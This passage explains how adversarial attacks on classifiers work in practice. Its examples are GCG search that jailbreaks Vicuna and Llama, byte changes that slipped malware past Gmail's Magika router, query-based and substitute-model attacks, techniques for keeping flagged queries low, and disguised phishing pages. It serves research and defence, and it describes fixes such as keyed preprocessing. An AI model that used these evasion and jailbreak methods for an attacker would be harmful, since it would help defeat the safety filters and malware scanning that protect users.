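The attack takes 500 × 512, or 256,000, evaluations of the model, plus 500 gradient computations. Without the gradient, trying every possible swap from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would take 640,000 evaluations for a single round. Even with the gradient, an attacker needs powerful graphics hardware to run Zou's targets that many times, since they had seven billion parameters or more.

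The search worked much better than earlier ones. In a test that required the model to produce an exact harmful sentence, it succeeded for 88% of the sentences with Vicuna-7B and 57% with Llama-2-7B-Chat, two language models with public parameters. AutoPrompt, an older method, succeeded for 25% and 3%. The only important difference was that AutoPrompt chose one position in advance in each round and considered swaps only there.

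Zou and colleagues also ran the search on 25 requests together, to find one added text that would work on all of them. The texts they found worked on 98% of new requests to Vicuna and 84% of new requests to Llama. Other people can copy such a text without repeating the search, and it sometimes works even against models whose parameters are secret.

Researchers have since worked on reducing the cost. *Mask-GCG* (2025) lists half a dozen attempts, among them a language model trained to write such texts directly, without a new search each time. The gradient itself is also expensive. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, replaced the backward pass with a simple formula that predicts the gradient from the model's internal state partway through the forward pass. In a one-step attack on the language model Qwen3-4B, their method produced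 60.5 altered inputs a second instead of 5.1. The share that succeeded fell from 12.6% to 6.8%, but the number of successes per second still rose more than sixfold. (This attack altered the numbers that represent the words inside the model, which only someone running the model himself can do.)

*Chatter Attack* (November 2026), a paper on making language models waste computing resources, still uses the original search when the attacker has the model.

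### Thirteen bytes

The bytes in a file also can't change by fractions. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues used greedy coordinate gradient search to attack Gmail's malware scanning. Gmail first checks an attachment against signatures of known malware. If nothing matches, Magika and some older programs choose a specialised scanner for it. The researchers tried to make Magika choose the wrong scanner.

Google released Magika, including its parameters, to the public in early 2024. The paper *Magika* acknowledges that attackers might use the open model to find small changes to a file that would mislead it, but says it might be hard to make such changes automatically without breaking the file.

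Nasr's team guessed that Gmail was running the same model that Google had published. They sent sample files through Gmail, which handled them as the public version predicted. The parameters were in fact identical. Anyone could therefore get white-box access to part of a live security system by downloading a free program, though such access is often dismissed as an unrealistic assumption.

Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. The attacker can ignore everything else, even in a file of several megabytes. Because a byte is a number from 0 to 255, the gradient indicates both which positions matter most and whether to raise or lower the value at each. The adjusted search tried random new values in that direction and kept the best.

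The researchers first tested the attack without requiring the altered files to still work. They used 1,130 files, ten for each of the 113 file types Magika then recognised, and changing five bytes in a file fooled Magika about 90% of the time.

Real malware has to open on the victim's computer, which rules out many of these changes. PDF readers look for certain bytes at the start of the file, and other formats contain lengths or checksums that must be right. The researchers restricted the search to bytes that the opening program ignores, such as comments in a PDF or names in a ZIP archive. An existing tool, Mitra, helped them find or create room for such bytes in 40 formats. In tests on seven common formats, changing 13 bytes was enough to evade Magika in 90% of cases. Changing more bytes worked every time, with Office documents needing the most changes.

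They also tested Gmail's full scanning process, which involves more than Magika, with the Gmail team's permission and using only their own accounts. Gmail's web page blocks a file whose name ends in ".exe" before any model processes it, and a file ending in ".pdf" goes to the PDF scanner however Magika classifies it. So they took a malicious PDF that popular antivirus programs did not recognise, altered it to mislead both Magika and older file-type detectors, and removed the ".pdf" from its name, after which Gmail delivered it.

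The recipient then had a file without an extension. Ubuntu, a version of Linux, still opened it in the PDF viewer because it identifies a file's type from its contents. On other systems, the attacker might have to persuade the victim to rename the file, which would make some people suspicious. The 90% success rate therefore applies only to the router. The study reports one successful demonstration of the full route into an inbox, which shows that the route existed but not how often it would have worked.

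### A secret the attacker can't download

The simplest fix would be for Gmail to run a different model from the one on the internet. Nasr and colleagues retrained Magika from a different random starting point and found that attacks computed on one version, changing ten bytes, fooled the other only 35% of the time. But an attacker can train several versions and look for changes that fool all of them. Adding more versions raised the success rate back towards that of a direct attack.

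They tried several stronger measures. Giving the private model a different internal design helped, as did changing which slices of the file it read and keeping the positions secret, but an attacker who trained enough varied copies could get around both. They also trained the public model so that its gradients pointed in different directions from the private model's, but this failed in the same way. Adversarial training made the model less accurate on ordinary files. Accuracy fell from 99% to 97% in a version trained to resist ten-byte changes, and at Gmail's volume, 2% of the files is billions a week. In a version trained for 15-byte changes, accuracy fell below 90%.

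The measure they chose scrambles each file with a secret key before Gmail's model processes it, using a single round of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). AES is a widely used cipher that scrambles data in blocks of 16 bytes and normally repeats its operations over several rounds. Full encryption would leave no pattern for the model to learn, but a single round leaves enough for accurate classification, provided the model has been trained on files scrambled with the same key. An attacker without the key can still train copies of the model, but those copies learn from differently scrambled files, so changes that fool them are much less likely to fool Gmail's model. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file.

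The researchers tested the defence against an attacker who trained 512 copies of the model, each with its own key. The attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed even 20% of the time. Google put the defence into Gmail, and the researchers report that none of their attacks still works there.

The number of changed bytes is a weak measure of how much harder this makes a malware author's work, as the researchers admit. A person may notice larger changes to a picture, but nobody reads the comments inside a PDF, and most common formats can hold more than 1,000 harmless bytes near the beginning. If 50 changes fail, the attacker can try 500, and with many changes, even random ones sometimes fool the model.

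Training the copies is a more convincing obstacle. The original Magika took six days and 21 hours to train on a machine with one high-end gaming graphics card. If each of the 512 copies took as long, that machine would be busy for almost ten years. A large organisation could still do this, and someone who stole the key and parameters could attack directly again. An attacker might also do without copies and send Gmail a very large number of test files. The defence is meant to remove the advantage of having the public model, and judging by these tests, it largely does.

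### What the attack took, and from whom

The study's ten researchers were unusually well qualified. Nasr and Nicholas Carlini were among the inventors of greedy coordinate gradient search. Seven of the others had helped build Magika, and one of them, Ange Albertini, had been publishing on the abuse of file formats for a decade. All ten worked at Google or Google DeepMind at the time, so they could ask the Gmail team for help.

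An ordinary criminal has no such team, but the original attack relied less on the team's special position than one might expect. Most of the necessary knowledge was public, since Google had announced that Magika routed Gmail's files and had described how the model worked. The attackers sent attachments to learn how Gmail treats file extensions. For access, they needed to download the model and have two email accounts.

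The attack on the public model also needed very little computing power. Magika's parameters take up one megabyte, and its makers measured 5.77 milliseconds per file on a single processor. Nasr and colleagues found little benefit in trying more than about 8,000 candidates in each round of the search. At that speed, a round of 8,000 takes less than a minute on an ordinary computer, and the attack needs only a few rounds because it changes only a few bytes. The same search against a large language model takes far more computing power.

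Much of the machine-learning skill was also available ready-made. The team describes its method as largely a straightforward application of the published search, whose code is public. It withheld its own attack code so that criminals could not use it in malware campaigns. Ready-made code for attacking image classifiers has been available even longer. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) documents a free library that runs the fast gradient sign method with a single function call. Hummel and his co-authors, who describe their study as accessible to students, needed only standard formulas, a public set of digits and a small network trained for two rounds. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents have started to write new search algorithms that outperform the published ones.

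So someone who can program and has the parameters of an undefended model no longer needs to understand much of the mathematics. Attackers still need that understanding when the standard code fails. To get around each defence, Athalye and his co-authors first had to work out why it stopped the usual attack, and in 2018 no library could do that for them. Adapting the search from words to bytes was easier, but it still required understanding the algorithm well enough to change it.

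Skill in the attacked field was harder to replace. The attacker needed working malware that signatures would miss before the gradient was of any use. He also had to know which parts of each format he could change and how the victim's computer would handle a file with no extension. Mitra does some of this work. The team designed the attack in two stages, starting from finished malware, because they thought that people who write malware and people who compute adversarial inputs are usually different people. A gang could divide the labour in the same way, with one specialist writing a program that disguises any PDF and the others only running it.

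No such program is known to have circulated. The team chose Gmail partly in response to the common observation that real attackers don't compute gradients. They argue that this is usually because some easier method exists. But in Gmail's case, they thought misleading the router was easier than building malware that could hide its behaviour from an advanced scanner.

### Open weights

Without the public release, the attackers would have had to train copies of Magika from scratch or probe Gmail with test files. Nasr and colleagues accept that publishing the model made the attack easier. But they argue that it also helped research, because outsiders could study a real security system instead of an invented one, and such work can lead to better defences. They also argue that the public version gives an attacker no advantage if the production version includes a secret like Gmail's.

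These are partly the judgements of people assessing their own product, and the history can be read less favourably. For more than a year, the parameters of a model in Gmail's defences were public, and its makers had written down the risk at the time. The people who followed it up happened to be colleagues. A criminal who did so first would have had no reason to tell Google, and because he could run the search on his own computer, Gmail would have received little besides the finished files. Keeping the parameters private would have helped less than it seems, since 35% of the attacks computed on a single copy still fooled a retrained model. The secret key made the large difference, and Google could have used one from the beginning while publishing everything else.

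Google still publishes the model. *Announcing Magika 1.0* (November 2025) introduced a version that recognises more than 200 file types and reported over a million downloads a month. Gmail's defence doesn't protect the people who download the model. Anyone who uses the public version unchanged to decide which scanner gets a file is as vulnerable as Gmail was before the repair. The team has released the code for its defence, but an operator who wants to use it must choose a key and train a private version, which takes millions of sample files and perhaps a week of computing. That work isn't worthwhile for someone who only wants to sort a folder.

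This solution works for Magika because Gmail's users never need a copy of the model that protects their mail. A company that releases a language model for others to run has no hidden version to rely on. Anyone who can run the model can also compute its gradients, as Zou's team did with Vicuna and Llama, and the developer can't count the attempted attacks or take back the copies.

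## Attacks through queries and substitute models

Most companies keep their models private, so an attacker usually can't compute gradients on the target. He can train a substitute model, craft inputs that fool it, and hope they also fool the target. Or he can repeatedly send altered inputs to the target and learn from its outputs. In laboratory tests, both approaches sometimes do almost as well as white-box attacks. Against a real product, success depends heavily on what outsiders can learn from it and how its owner responds to suspicious inputs.

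### Training a stand-in

A substitute model gives the attacker white-box access to something that resembles the target. He collects examples, trains the substitute, and runs projected gradient descent or a similar attack on it. He sends the target only the finished input, so its owner doesn't see a series of failed attempts. However, an input that fools the substitute may not fool the target. Such transfer was unreliable even between two versions of Magika.

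Published success rates for transfer attacks vary widely. Fenaux and Kerschbaum compared four such attacks on networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The average success rates were 93.5%, 79.7%, 72.4% and 19.1%, the last from a single target network. One attack succeeded 89.6% of the time against one network and 45.4% against another. The three more successful attacks assumed that the attacker had the target's training data and knew how the target was trained and which designs it might have. None of the four was tested against a defended model. Fenaux and Kerschbaum also warn that such rates overstate the strength of attacks on models that already make many mistakes, and several of these networks misclassified about a quarter of the unaltered photographs.

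A real attacker rarely knows so much. In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) describe trying to test the commercial models of large technology companies and getting stuck at the first step because they didn't know what data or design to use for the substitute. They then measured how much a wrong guess weakens an attack. They downloaded pictures from Google and Bing for three simple tasks, such as telling cats from dogs, and trained 72 networks that differed in the source of the pictures, the network's design and the proportions of the two classes. For each task, they used each network as the substitute and tried the resulting crafted inputs on all the others.

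The success rate fell most when the substitute and target networks had different designs, and most attacks then almost failed. Different pictures or class proportions also lowered it. Transfer also depended on the task. Few attacks transferred between networks that distinguished bicycles from motorbikes almost perfectly, but many transferred between networks that distinguished men from women with more mistakes.

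When one class made up only a fifth of the target network's training images, an attacker could easily make the network mistake that class for the common one, but had great difficulty causing the opposite error. This is a problem for detectors, because the things they look for are often rare in their training data.

Alecci and colleagues also tried edits that need no model, such as blurring a picture or covering part of it with a black square. In each task, these beat the computed attacks in 79 to 101 of 336 comparisons, mostly where the substitute and the target had different designs. An attacker who guesses the design wrongly may therefore gain little by computing an attack instead of making a simple edit. However, the experiment allowed fairly heavy damage to the pictures, and the black square, the most successful simple edit, did the most damage.

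If the attacker can't find suitable labelled data, he can send his own examples to the target, record the labels it returns, and train the substitute to reproduce them, including the mistakes. He doesn't have to guess how the target classifies a doubtful message, because he can send the message and record the result.

### The scores in Proofpoint's bounced mail

In 2019, Nick Landers and another researcher used this method to copy part of Proofpoint Email Protection, a commercial spam filter for companies' incoming mail. *PT-2020-10610* (2020), an entry in Positive Technologies' vulnerability database, credits them with the finding.

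The filter wrote details of its spam scoring into each message's headers, the technical lines that mail programs normally hide. Customers used these lines to see the scores in their other software. The sender of a message doesn't normally see the headers it has on arrival, but Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explains how he could get them back:

1. He writes to an address that doesn't exist at a company that uses the filter.
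2. The filter scores the message and passes it to the company's own mail server.
3. That server finds no such person and returns a "bounce" message, which includes the headers with the scores.

Each bounce gave the sender a numerical score for a message he had written. Such a score reveals small effects directly, unlike the verdicts that Lowd and Meek's spammer collected. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* says that an attacker could use the collected scores to build a "copy-cat" model, study what it had learned, and write emails that would score better.

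Proofpoint argued that this would help a spammer very little. It said that the researchers had modelled an intermediate score, which the product did not use directly to block spam, and that the engine behind the score detected only spam, not malware. Most customers also used a newer engine that updated its scoring continually and separately for each recipient, and the company changed its spam rules every five minutes. It rated the flaw 3.7 out of 10, or "low".

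These arguments come from the product's vendor, but they are reasonable within limits. A copy of one intermediate score can't reliably predict whether a message will arrive, particularly if the rules have changed since the attacker trained the copy. The attacker could still use it to find wording that the engine scores as less spam-like. Proofpoint accepted that all versions of the product were affected, and its reply contains no measurement of how much the copy helped.

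Customers could easily fix the problem by setting the filter to reject mail for non-existent recipients, which would prevent the bounce, or by stopping it from adding the scores to the headers. Both fixes leave the model unchanged, which may be why the case fits the CVE system better than most model weaknesses do.

### Estimating a gradient from scores

An attacker can also use scores without training a model. Suppose a classifier gives the correct label a score of 0.800. Brightening one pixel by 0.01 lowers the score to 0.799, and darkening it by 0.01 instead raises the score to 0.801. The score changes by −0.002 over a distance of 0.02, which is a slope of −0.1. This slope approximates one entry of the gradient, which the attacker could compute directly if he had the model's parameters.

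The attacker needs such an entry for every value in the picture. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so measuring each one in both directions takes 301,056 queries for a single step of an attack that may need hundreds. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) calculates 536,406 queries for a network that takes larger pictures. Its attack avoids most of these queries by changing a few pixel values at a time, with a preference for the important ones.

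Testing every pixel separately turned out to be unnecessary. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, changed all of them at once, using patterns of random noise:

g ≈ (1 / 2nσ) × Σ [P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ

Here P is the score of the label the attacker wants, x is the current picture, each uᵢ is one of n random patterns, and σ is a small number that sets their strength. The attacker adds a pattern to the picture and queries the model for the score, then subtracts the pattern from the picture and queries again. If adding the pattern gave the higher score, it counts towards the estimate with a plus sign, and otherwise with a minus sign. With 50 patterns, a step takes 100 queries instead of 301,056. The estimate is crude, but projected gradient descent uses only the sign of each entry and can correct errors at the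 next step.

Ilyas and colleagues set themselves a harder task than causing any error, since the network had to give one particular wrong label, chosen at random. No pixel value could change by more than 0.05. The number of queries depended heavily on how much the network revealed:

| What the target returns | Success rate | Median number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 |
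| The top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

An attacker who sees only the top label and its score can start from a real picture of the target class, the one the model should be tricked into choosing, and gradually make it more like the original picture while keeping the target label on top. If the model gives no scores, the attacker can create a substitute score by adding random noise to the picture many times and counting how often the target label stays on top.

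Query fees limit these attacks, but not severely. At the time, Clarifai, an image-recognition company, charged from $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At that rate, 11,550 queries cost less than $30 and 2.7 million cost about $6,500. Ilyas and colleagues also fooled Google's commercial image classifier, which returned scores for only a few labels. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) estimates that one of their pictures took about 20,000 queries.

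Attackers can work without the gradient. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) first covers the picture with faint vertical stripes in random colours. It then picks a square at a random position, shifts its colours as far as the limit allows, and keeps the change if the correct label's lead over its nearest rival shrinks. The squares get smaller as the search continues. Squares work well because the first layers of most image networks process small square patches of the picture.

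With the same limit of 0.05 per pixel value, the search needed averages of 197, 73 and 31 queries to fool three ImageNet networks, and failed on fewer than 1% of pictures. The median for the third network was one query, so the stripes alone were often enough. These figures are for causing any error at all, so they can't be compared directly with the 11,550.

The random search also gets past defences that work by spoiling the gradient. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested it on a digit classifier that Mądry's group had trained to resist attacks that limit the change to each pixel. They limited the total change to the image instead. The classifier still got 36% of the digits right under projected gradient descent with 100 restarts, but only 2.4% under a single run of the random search.

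### When only the verdict comes back

Many products return only a decision, and a small change to the picture usually leaves that decision as it was.

The Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, starts with a picture that the model already gets wrong, such as pure noise, and moves it towards the original in small random steps. The attacker undoes any step that makes the model classify the picture correctly. The picture moves along the boundary between right and wrong answers and looks more and more like the original, while the model continues to misclassify it. Brendel and colleagues used the method on two of Clarifai's models, one for brands and one for celebrities.

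The walk is slow because it uses little of the information in each query's answer. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) describes a version that needs fewer queries. The attack finds a point on the boundary by repeatedly halving the distance between a picture the model gets wrong and the original. It then tries small random changes around that point and records which ones produce a wrong answer. Averaging these results gives a direction that leads away from the boundary. The attack moves in that direction and repeats the process from the new point.

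On 100 ImageNet photographs, the median size of the change the newer attack needed fell from 0.057 per pixel value after 1,000 queries to 0.017 after 5,000 and 0.007 after 20,000. The Boundary Attack needed 0.234 after 5,000 queries. Forcing one particular wrong label was much harder, and the newer attack needed changes of 0.091 even after 20,000 queries. Researchers have continued to reduce the number of queries, for example in *ADBA* (2024).

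Repeating these attacks takes little skill. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) describes a score-based method that fits into fewer than 20 lines of code. HopSkipJumpAttack comes ready-made in two free libraries, CleverHans and Foolbox. Its user doesn't need to know how the target works or train a model, but does need a target that will answer thousands of queries about nearly identical images.

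### The price of a blocked query

Researchers mostly compare these attacks by the total number of queries, counting every query equally. This makes sense for a service that charges a fixed fee per query, but much less for a filter whose owner is trying to keep the attacker out. A social network may close someone's account over a few forbidden pictures, even though it would accept hundreds of holiday photographs from the same person.

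Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, propose counting flagged queries separately. A query is flagged if the model puts it in the class the attacker is trying to escape. They write the attacker's cost as

cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged

where Q_total is the number of all queries, Q_flagged is the number of flagged ones, c₀ is the basic price of any query, and c_flagged is the additional price of being caught. In every attack they measured, the target flagged at least half of the queries. An attack called RayS needed only 328 queries to reach a small change on ImageNet pictures, but 244 of these were flagged. For HopSkipJumpAttack, the figures were 3,591 and 1,789.

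The attacker can reduce the number of flagged queries by sending more unflagged ones. Suppose he is searching the line between a harmless picture and a forbidden one for the point where a filter starts flagging, and there are 1,000 possible positions. Halving the search range each time takes about ten queries, of which the filter flags about five. If he instead starts at the harmless end and moves one position at a time, he may need 1,000 queries, but the filter flags only the last. As a compromise, he can move 32 positions at a time until a query is flagged, return to the last safe position, and continue one position at a time. This takes at most about 64 queries, two of them flagged. The same reasoning solves a well-known puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall, which explains the paper's title.

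Debenedetti and colleagues built this kind of search into RayS and tried it on a commercial detector of nudity and sexual content, using 200 pictures. The original attack took 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged, while the modified one took 311, of which 79 were flagged. If each flagged query counts against the attacker as much as 1,000 ordinary ones, the modified attack's total is less than half the original's, even though it sends more queries. The changes to the pictures were noticeable, but the content was still recognisable.

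To translate this into accounts, they used Meta's published rules, which barred a user from posting for a day after seven violations. To disguise one picture, an attacker who abandoned each account at that point would need about 25 accounts for the original attack and 12 for the modified one. They calculated these figures without testing the attacks on Facebook, and the detector they attacked did not punish anyone for flagged queries. But the number of accounts gives a better idea of the difficulty than the number 225 does. People sell accounts in bulk, so needing several makes the attack more expensive but not impossible.

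Avoiding flagged queries isn't always worthwhile. When the attacker limited the overall size of the change instead of the change to each pixel, doing so multiplied the total number of queries by 350 to 1,420. Debenedetti and colleagues doubt that such attacks are practical against real systems. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) proposes search methods that balance flagged and unflagged queries instead of simply avoiding flagged ones.

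A provider can also watch for attacks without waiting for a query to be flagged. The queries in these searches are nearly identical, unlike ordinary customers' pictures, so software can compare each new input with earlier ones and raise an alarm when too many are alike. Debenedetti and colleagues mention two such detectors but did not test their attacks against them. Their careful search would probably do badly, because it moves one position at a time and so produces a long series of almost indistinguishable pictures. The attacker would do better to send fewer queries that differ more from one another. Dividing them among several accounts would also defeat a detector that examines each account separately, but not one that compares inputs across all accounts. A substitute model avoids the problem if the attacker can train it without querying the target. If he needs the target to label forbidden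 examples, those queries may be flagged as well.

### What real systems let outsiders do

All these methods except pure transfer require the attacker to send inputs to the target and see its outputs. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 people who work with AI in industry what outsiders could do with their systems. About a third (32.8%) said outsiders could both send inputs and see the outputs. A quarter (25.1%) gave outsiders no access to inputs, outputs, training data or parameters. In 7.4% of cases, outsiders could send inputs but not see the outputs, which leaves an attacker with transfer or guesswork. Another quarter of the participants skipped at least one of the questions.

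By this measure, 34.6% of the systems gave outsiders enough access for a black-box evasion attack, and 4.1% gave enough for a white-box one. These figures measure only the opportunity to attack. Nobody attacked the systems, and some may have had good defences or nothing worth attacking.

The survey also asked how many queries an outsider could send:

| Queries allowed | Share of participants |
|---|---|
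| None | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | 15.6% |
| No answer | 19.1% |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers often assume attackers can do more than they can in practice. Of the 11 black-box attacks they used for comparison, eight needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, and very few participants set their limit in that range. The criticism is fair for systems that allow fewer than 100 queries or none. But almost 29% of participants allowed at least 100, and more than half of those set no limit, so an attack that needs 1,000 queries still has many possible targets. Participants' knowledge of security made no measurable difference to how much access they gave.

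Many of the systems also took smaller inputs than the image classifiers in the experiments. About 27% of the participants worked with inputs of only 10 to 100 values, and another 26% with 100 to 1,000. For an input of 100 values, even the naive method of testing each value in both directions takes only 200 queries a step. But the attacker may not be free to change those values, since his age or payment history is harder to alter than the pixels of a photograph.

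The respondents came largely from Europe and North America and were recruited through personal contacts, social media and online groups. The survey ran from April to July 2023 and excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so it provides little evidence about products built on language models. It also records only the access that practitioners knew they were giving. For example, a Proofpoint customer answering the same questions in early 2019 would probably have said that outsiders couldn't see the spam scores.

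## Getting past detectors by hand

An attacker who wants to disguise a photograph can change any pixel and still have a photograph. Few criminals have that much freedom. A malware author who changes the wrong byte may crash his program, a fake bank page has to keep looking like the bank's, and computers discard network traffic with faulty headers. Researchers have mostly studied the easier case of images. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reviews the 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 63% used images in their experiments, while only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion.

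### From features back to a working program

A malware detector for Android phones may reduce an app to a list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether it asks to read text messages. An attacker who has the detector's weights can easily use the gradient to work out which facts to change. He then needs a real app that matches the new list, and he can't derive one from the gradient. Many different apps share the same list, and some lists don't match any working app. Finding a suitable app is called the inverse feature-mapping problem. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) formally sets out the conditions a solution must satisfy.

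They call the real object z and its features x, so that x = φ(z), where φ is the procedure that extracts the features. The attacker applies a sequence of changes, T, and gets a new object, T(z). He has to meet four constraints:

1. He can use only the transformations available to him. He may be able to add code to an app, for example, but not remove any.
2. The object must keep its function. No general procedure can decide whether two programs do the same thing, so Pierazzi and colleagues define this by a set of tests on which the old and new objects must give the same results.
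3. The object must look plausible to a person who inspects it, which usually only people can judge.
4. The changes must survive preprocessing, which is whatever the system does to an input before the model gets it, such as compressing a picture or deleting code that never runs.

The new object's features are then

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

where δ is the change the attacker wanted and η is everything else that changed because he had to meet the constraints. Pierazzi and colleagues call η the side-effect features.

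Suppose a linear detector flags any app that scores above zero, and a malicious app scores 1.0. The attacker finds that calling a certain map service has a weight of −1.2, so adding the call should lower the score to −0.2. But the call works only if the app also asks for the user's location, which has a weight of 0.5, and includes a library with a weight of −0.1. The finished app scores 0.2, so the detector still flags it. In a real app, the attacker often can't calculate these side effects in advance, because they depend on what the app already contains.

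Pierazzi and colleagues also proved that an attack on a real object can exist only if some permitted change to the features fools the model. If the attacker can also build an object for every permitted set of feature values, success is certain. Pictures come close to meeting this second condition, but programs generally don't. So a researcher who fools a malware detector by editing lists of features has shown only that an attack with a real program is not ruled out.

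Attackers can still meet these constraints. Pierazzi's team wrote a program that searches harmless apps for code with a useful feature, extracts it together with whatever it needs to run, and adds it to a piece of malware. Because the program only adds code, the malicious part keeps working. In tests using a collection of 170,000 apps, the program got malware past both DREBIN, a well-known linear detector, and a version of DREBIN hardened against such attacks. It took a few minutes per app on average. The attacker in these tests knew everything about the detector. Some earlier attacks had failed the fourth constraint. One added requests for permissions that the app never used, which a defender could delete before classifying the app.

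Realistic attacks also take more computing time. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) compared realistic and unrealistic attacks on a malware detector. The unrealistic attack, projected gradient descent on the features, took 0.002 seconds per example, while an attack that altered real Windows programs took 45.3 seconds, or 22,650 times as long. For text, the realistic attacks took only four or five times as long as the unrealistic one. The difference matters most to a defender who wants many thousands of examples for adversarial training, since a criminal who needs one working file can wait 45 seconds. The defender can't always use unrealistic examples instead, because training on them did little to protect the malware detector from the realistic attack, although it did work for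 a detector of botnets (networks of hijacked computers).

### Traffic that still has to arrive

Network intrusion detectors watch a company's traffic for signs of a break-in. Those that use machine learning usually work from a summary of each connection, with features such as its length, the number of packets in each direction and the protocol. In *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, first posted in 2023, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) collect the reasons why computed changes to such a summary rarely turn into real traffic.

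Some of the numbers that describe network traffic can't be changed slightly. A flag is either 0 or 1, and many protocol numbers have no meaning. Other numbers depend on one another, so a connection can't last longer if it has the same number of packets and shorter gaps between them. The victim's computer, not the attacker, determines the size and timing of the replies. If the attacker puts a false length in a packet's header, the receiving computer discards the packet. If he edits the contents, he may break the attack he is trying to hide, such as an SQL injection.

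The attacker also probably doesn't know which features the intrusion detector uses, and a company has no reason to show outsiders what its detector decided. Some researchers assume instead that the attacker has already gained access to the detector and can query it. elShehaby and Matrawy reply that someone with that much access could try different changes until one worked, without computing any gradients.

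They think an outsider has three possible routes: making blind changes to his traffic, finding some indirect sign of the detector's verdicts, or training a substitute model on up-to-date data like the target's. Even a good substitute may not stay useful for long. Their experiments suggest that regularly retraining the detector on new traffic can weaken gradient attacks, even if the new data contains no adversarial examples.

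Studies that leave out these obstacles report high success rates. Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, computed eight attacks against a substitute network and tested them on fifteen detection models. The average success rate was 41%, and a group of models with adversarial training reduced it to 3%. But the experiment altered flow records, which are summaries of connections, so it doesn't show that an intruder could disguise 41% of his attacks.

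In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), elShehaby and Matrawy deliberately gave the attacker the model and let him edit its features directly. They tested about 2,200 configurations and found that a small network with one hidden layer and 30 features resisted attack better than deep networks with adversarial training. Under the largest changes, attacks on the small network succeeded less than 30% of the time, compared with more than 50% or 60% for the deep ones. The researchers attribute part of this to a component whose gradient is often exactly zero, which leaves the attacker less information to follow. This explanation calls for caution, because Athalye and colleagues broke several image defences that worked by denying the attacker a usable gradient.

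The same paper describes blind changes as the most practical attack on real detectors, because they require no knowledge of the model and no queries. The attacker alters his traffic in ways he knows won't stop it from working, then sees whether the intrusion succeeds.

### What a spammer has to get past

Experienced criminals can take the same approach in other fields. They start with changes that don't interfere with the fraud and look for one that also misleads the model. Every version they try still works, so they don't have to turn a list of features into a working object.

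Adding innocent words to spam is an old way to get past a filter by hand. Random words did little in Lowd and Meek's tests, but someone who regularly writes to accountants can guess what accountants' ordinary mail contains without knowing any of the filter's weights.

Large companies rarely rely on one filter. In the first of their three case studies, Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Meta, describe the four layers of defence a spammer faces when trying to post a pornographic picture with a link on Facebook. The first looks for automation, such as scripts that post by themselves. The second checks whether the account is fake or stolen, and the third whether it behaves like an ordinary user's, for example in how fast it acts. Only the fourth examines the content, using the kind of image and text classifiers that researchers usually attack.

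A blocked spammer generally can't tell which layer caught him. Facebook may ban him, remove the post, make him prove he is human, or wait before acting. It may also let him post less often because another layer flagged his account as slightly suspicious. An attack that sends thousands of nearly identical pictures would probably fail at the first layer, before the attacker learned anything about the image classifier.

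A spammer who posted rarely and imitated ordinary users carefully would be harder to catch. Apruzzese and colleagues expect few people to do this, because a single spam post earns almost nothing and professionals have to post in bulk. Their account shows how the defences work together but gives no figures for how much spam each layer stops.

### A hundred phishing pages

For their second case study, Apruzzese and colleagues looked for adversarial inputs among real phishing pages. A security company gave them access to its detector's records. The detector uses several image classifiers to recognise logos, compare pages with genuine ones and find login forms. A phisher can't see the detector's verdicts directly. To learn whether it had caught his page, he would have to subscribe to the product, visit the page and wait to see whether the company added it to its blocklist.

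The detector sends pages it cannot classify confidently to human analysts. In July 2022 it examined hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain. The researchers searched only imitations of the 40 sites that phishers targeted most. Two of them looked through about 4,600 screenshots until they found 100 that somebody might have altered to mislead the classifiers. The rest differed from the training data for other reasons, such as a company's new logo.

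They then recorded what the phishers had done:

| Change to the page | Number of pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised login wording | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The numbers add up to 147 because some pages combined several changes. Anyone with a basic image editor could make most of these changes. Blurring, cropping and stretching interfere with software that reads text in pictures, and phishers have used such methods for decades. The phisher needs to know which parts of a page identify the company and how much damage to the page a hurried visitor will overlook.

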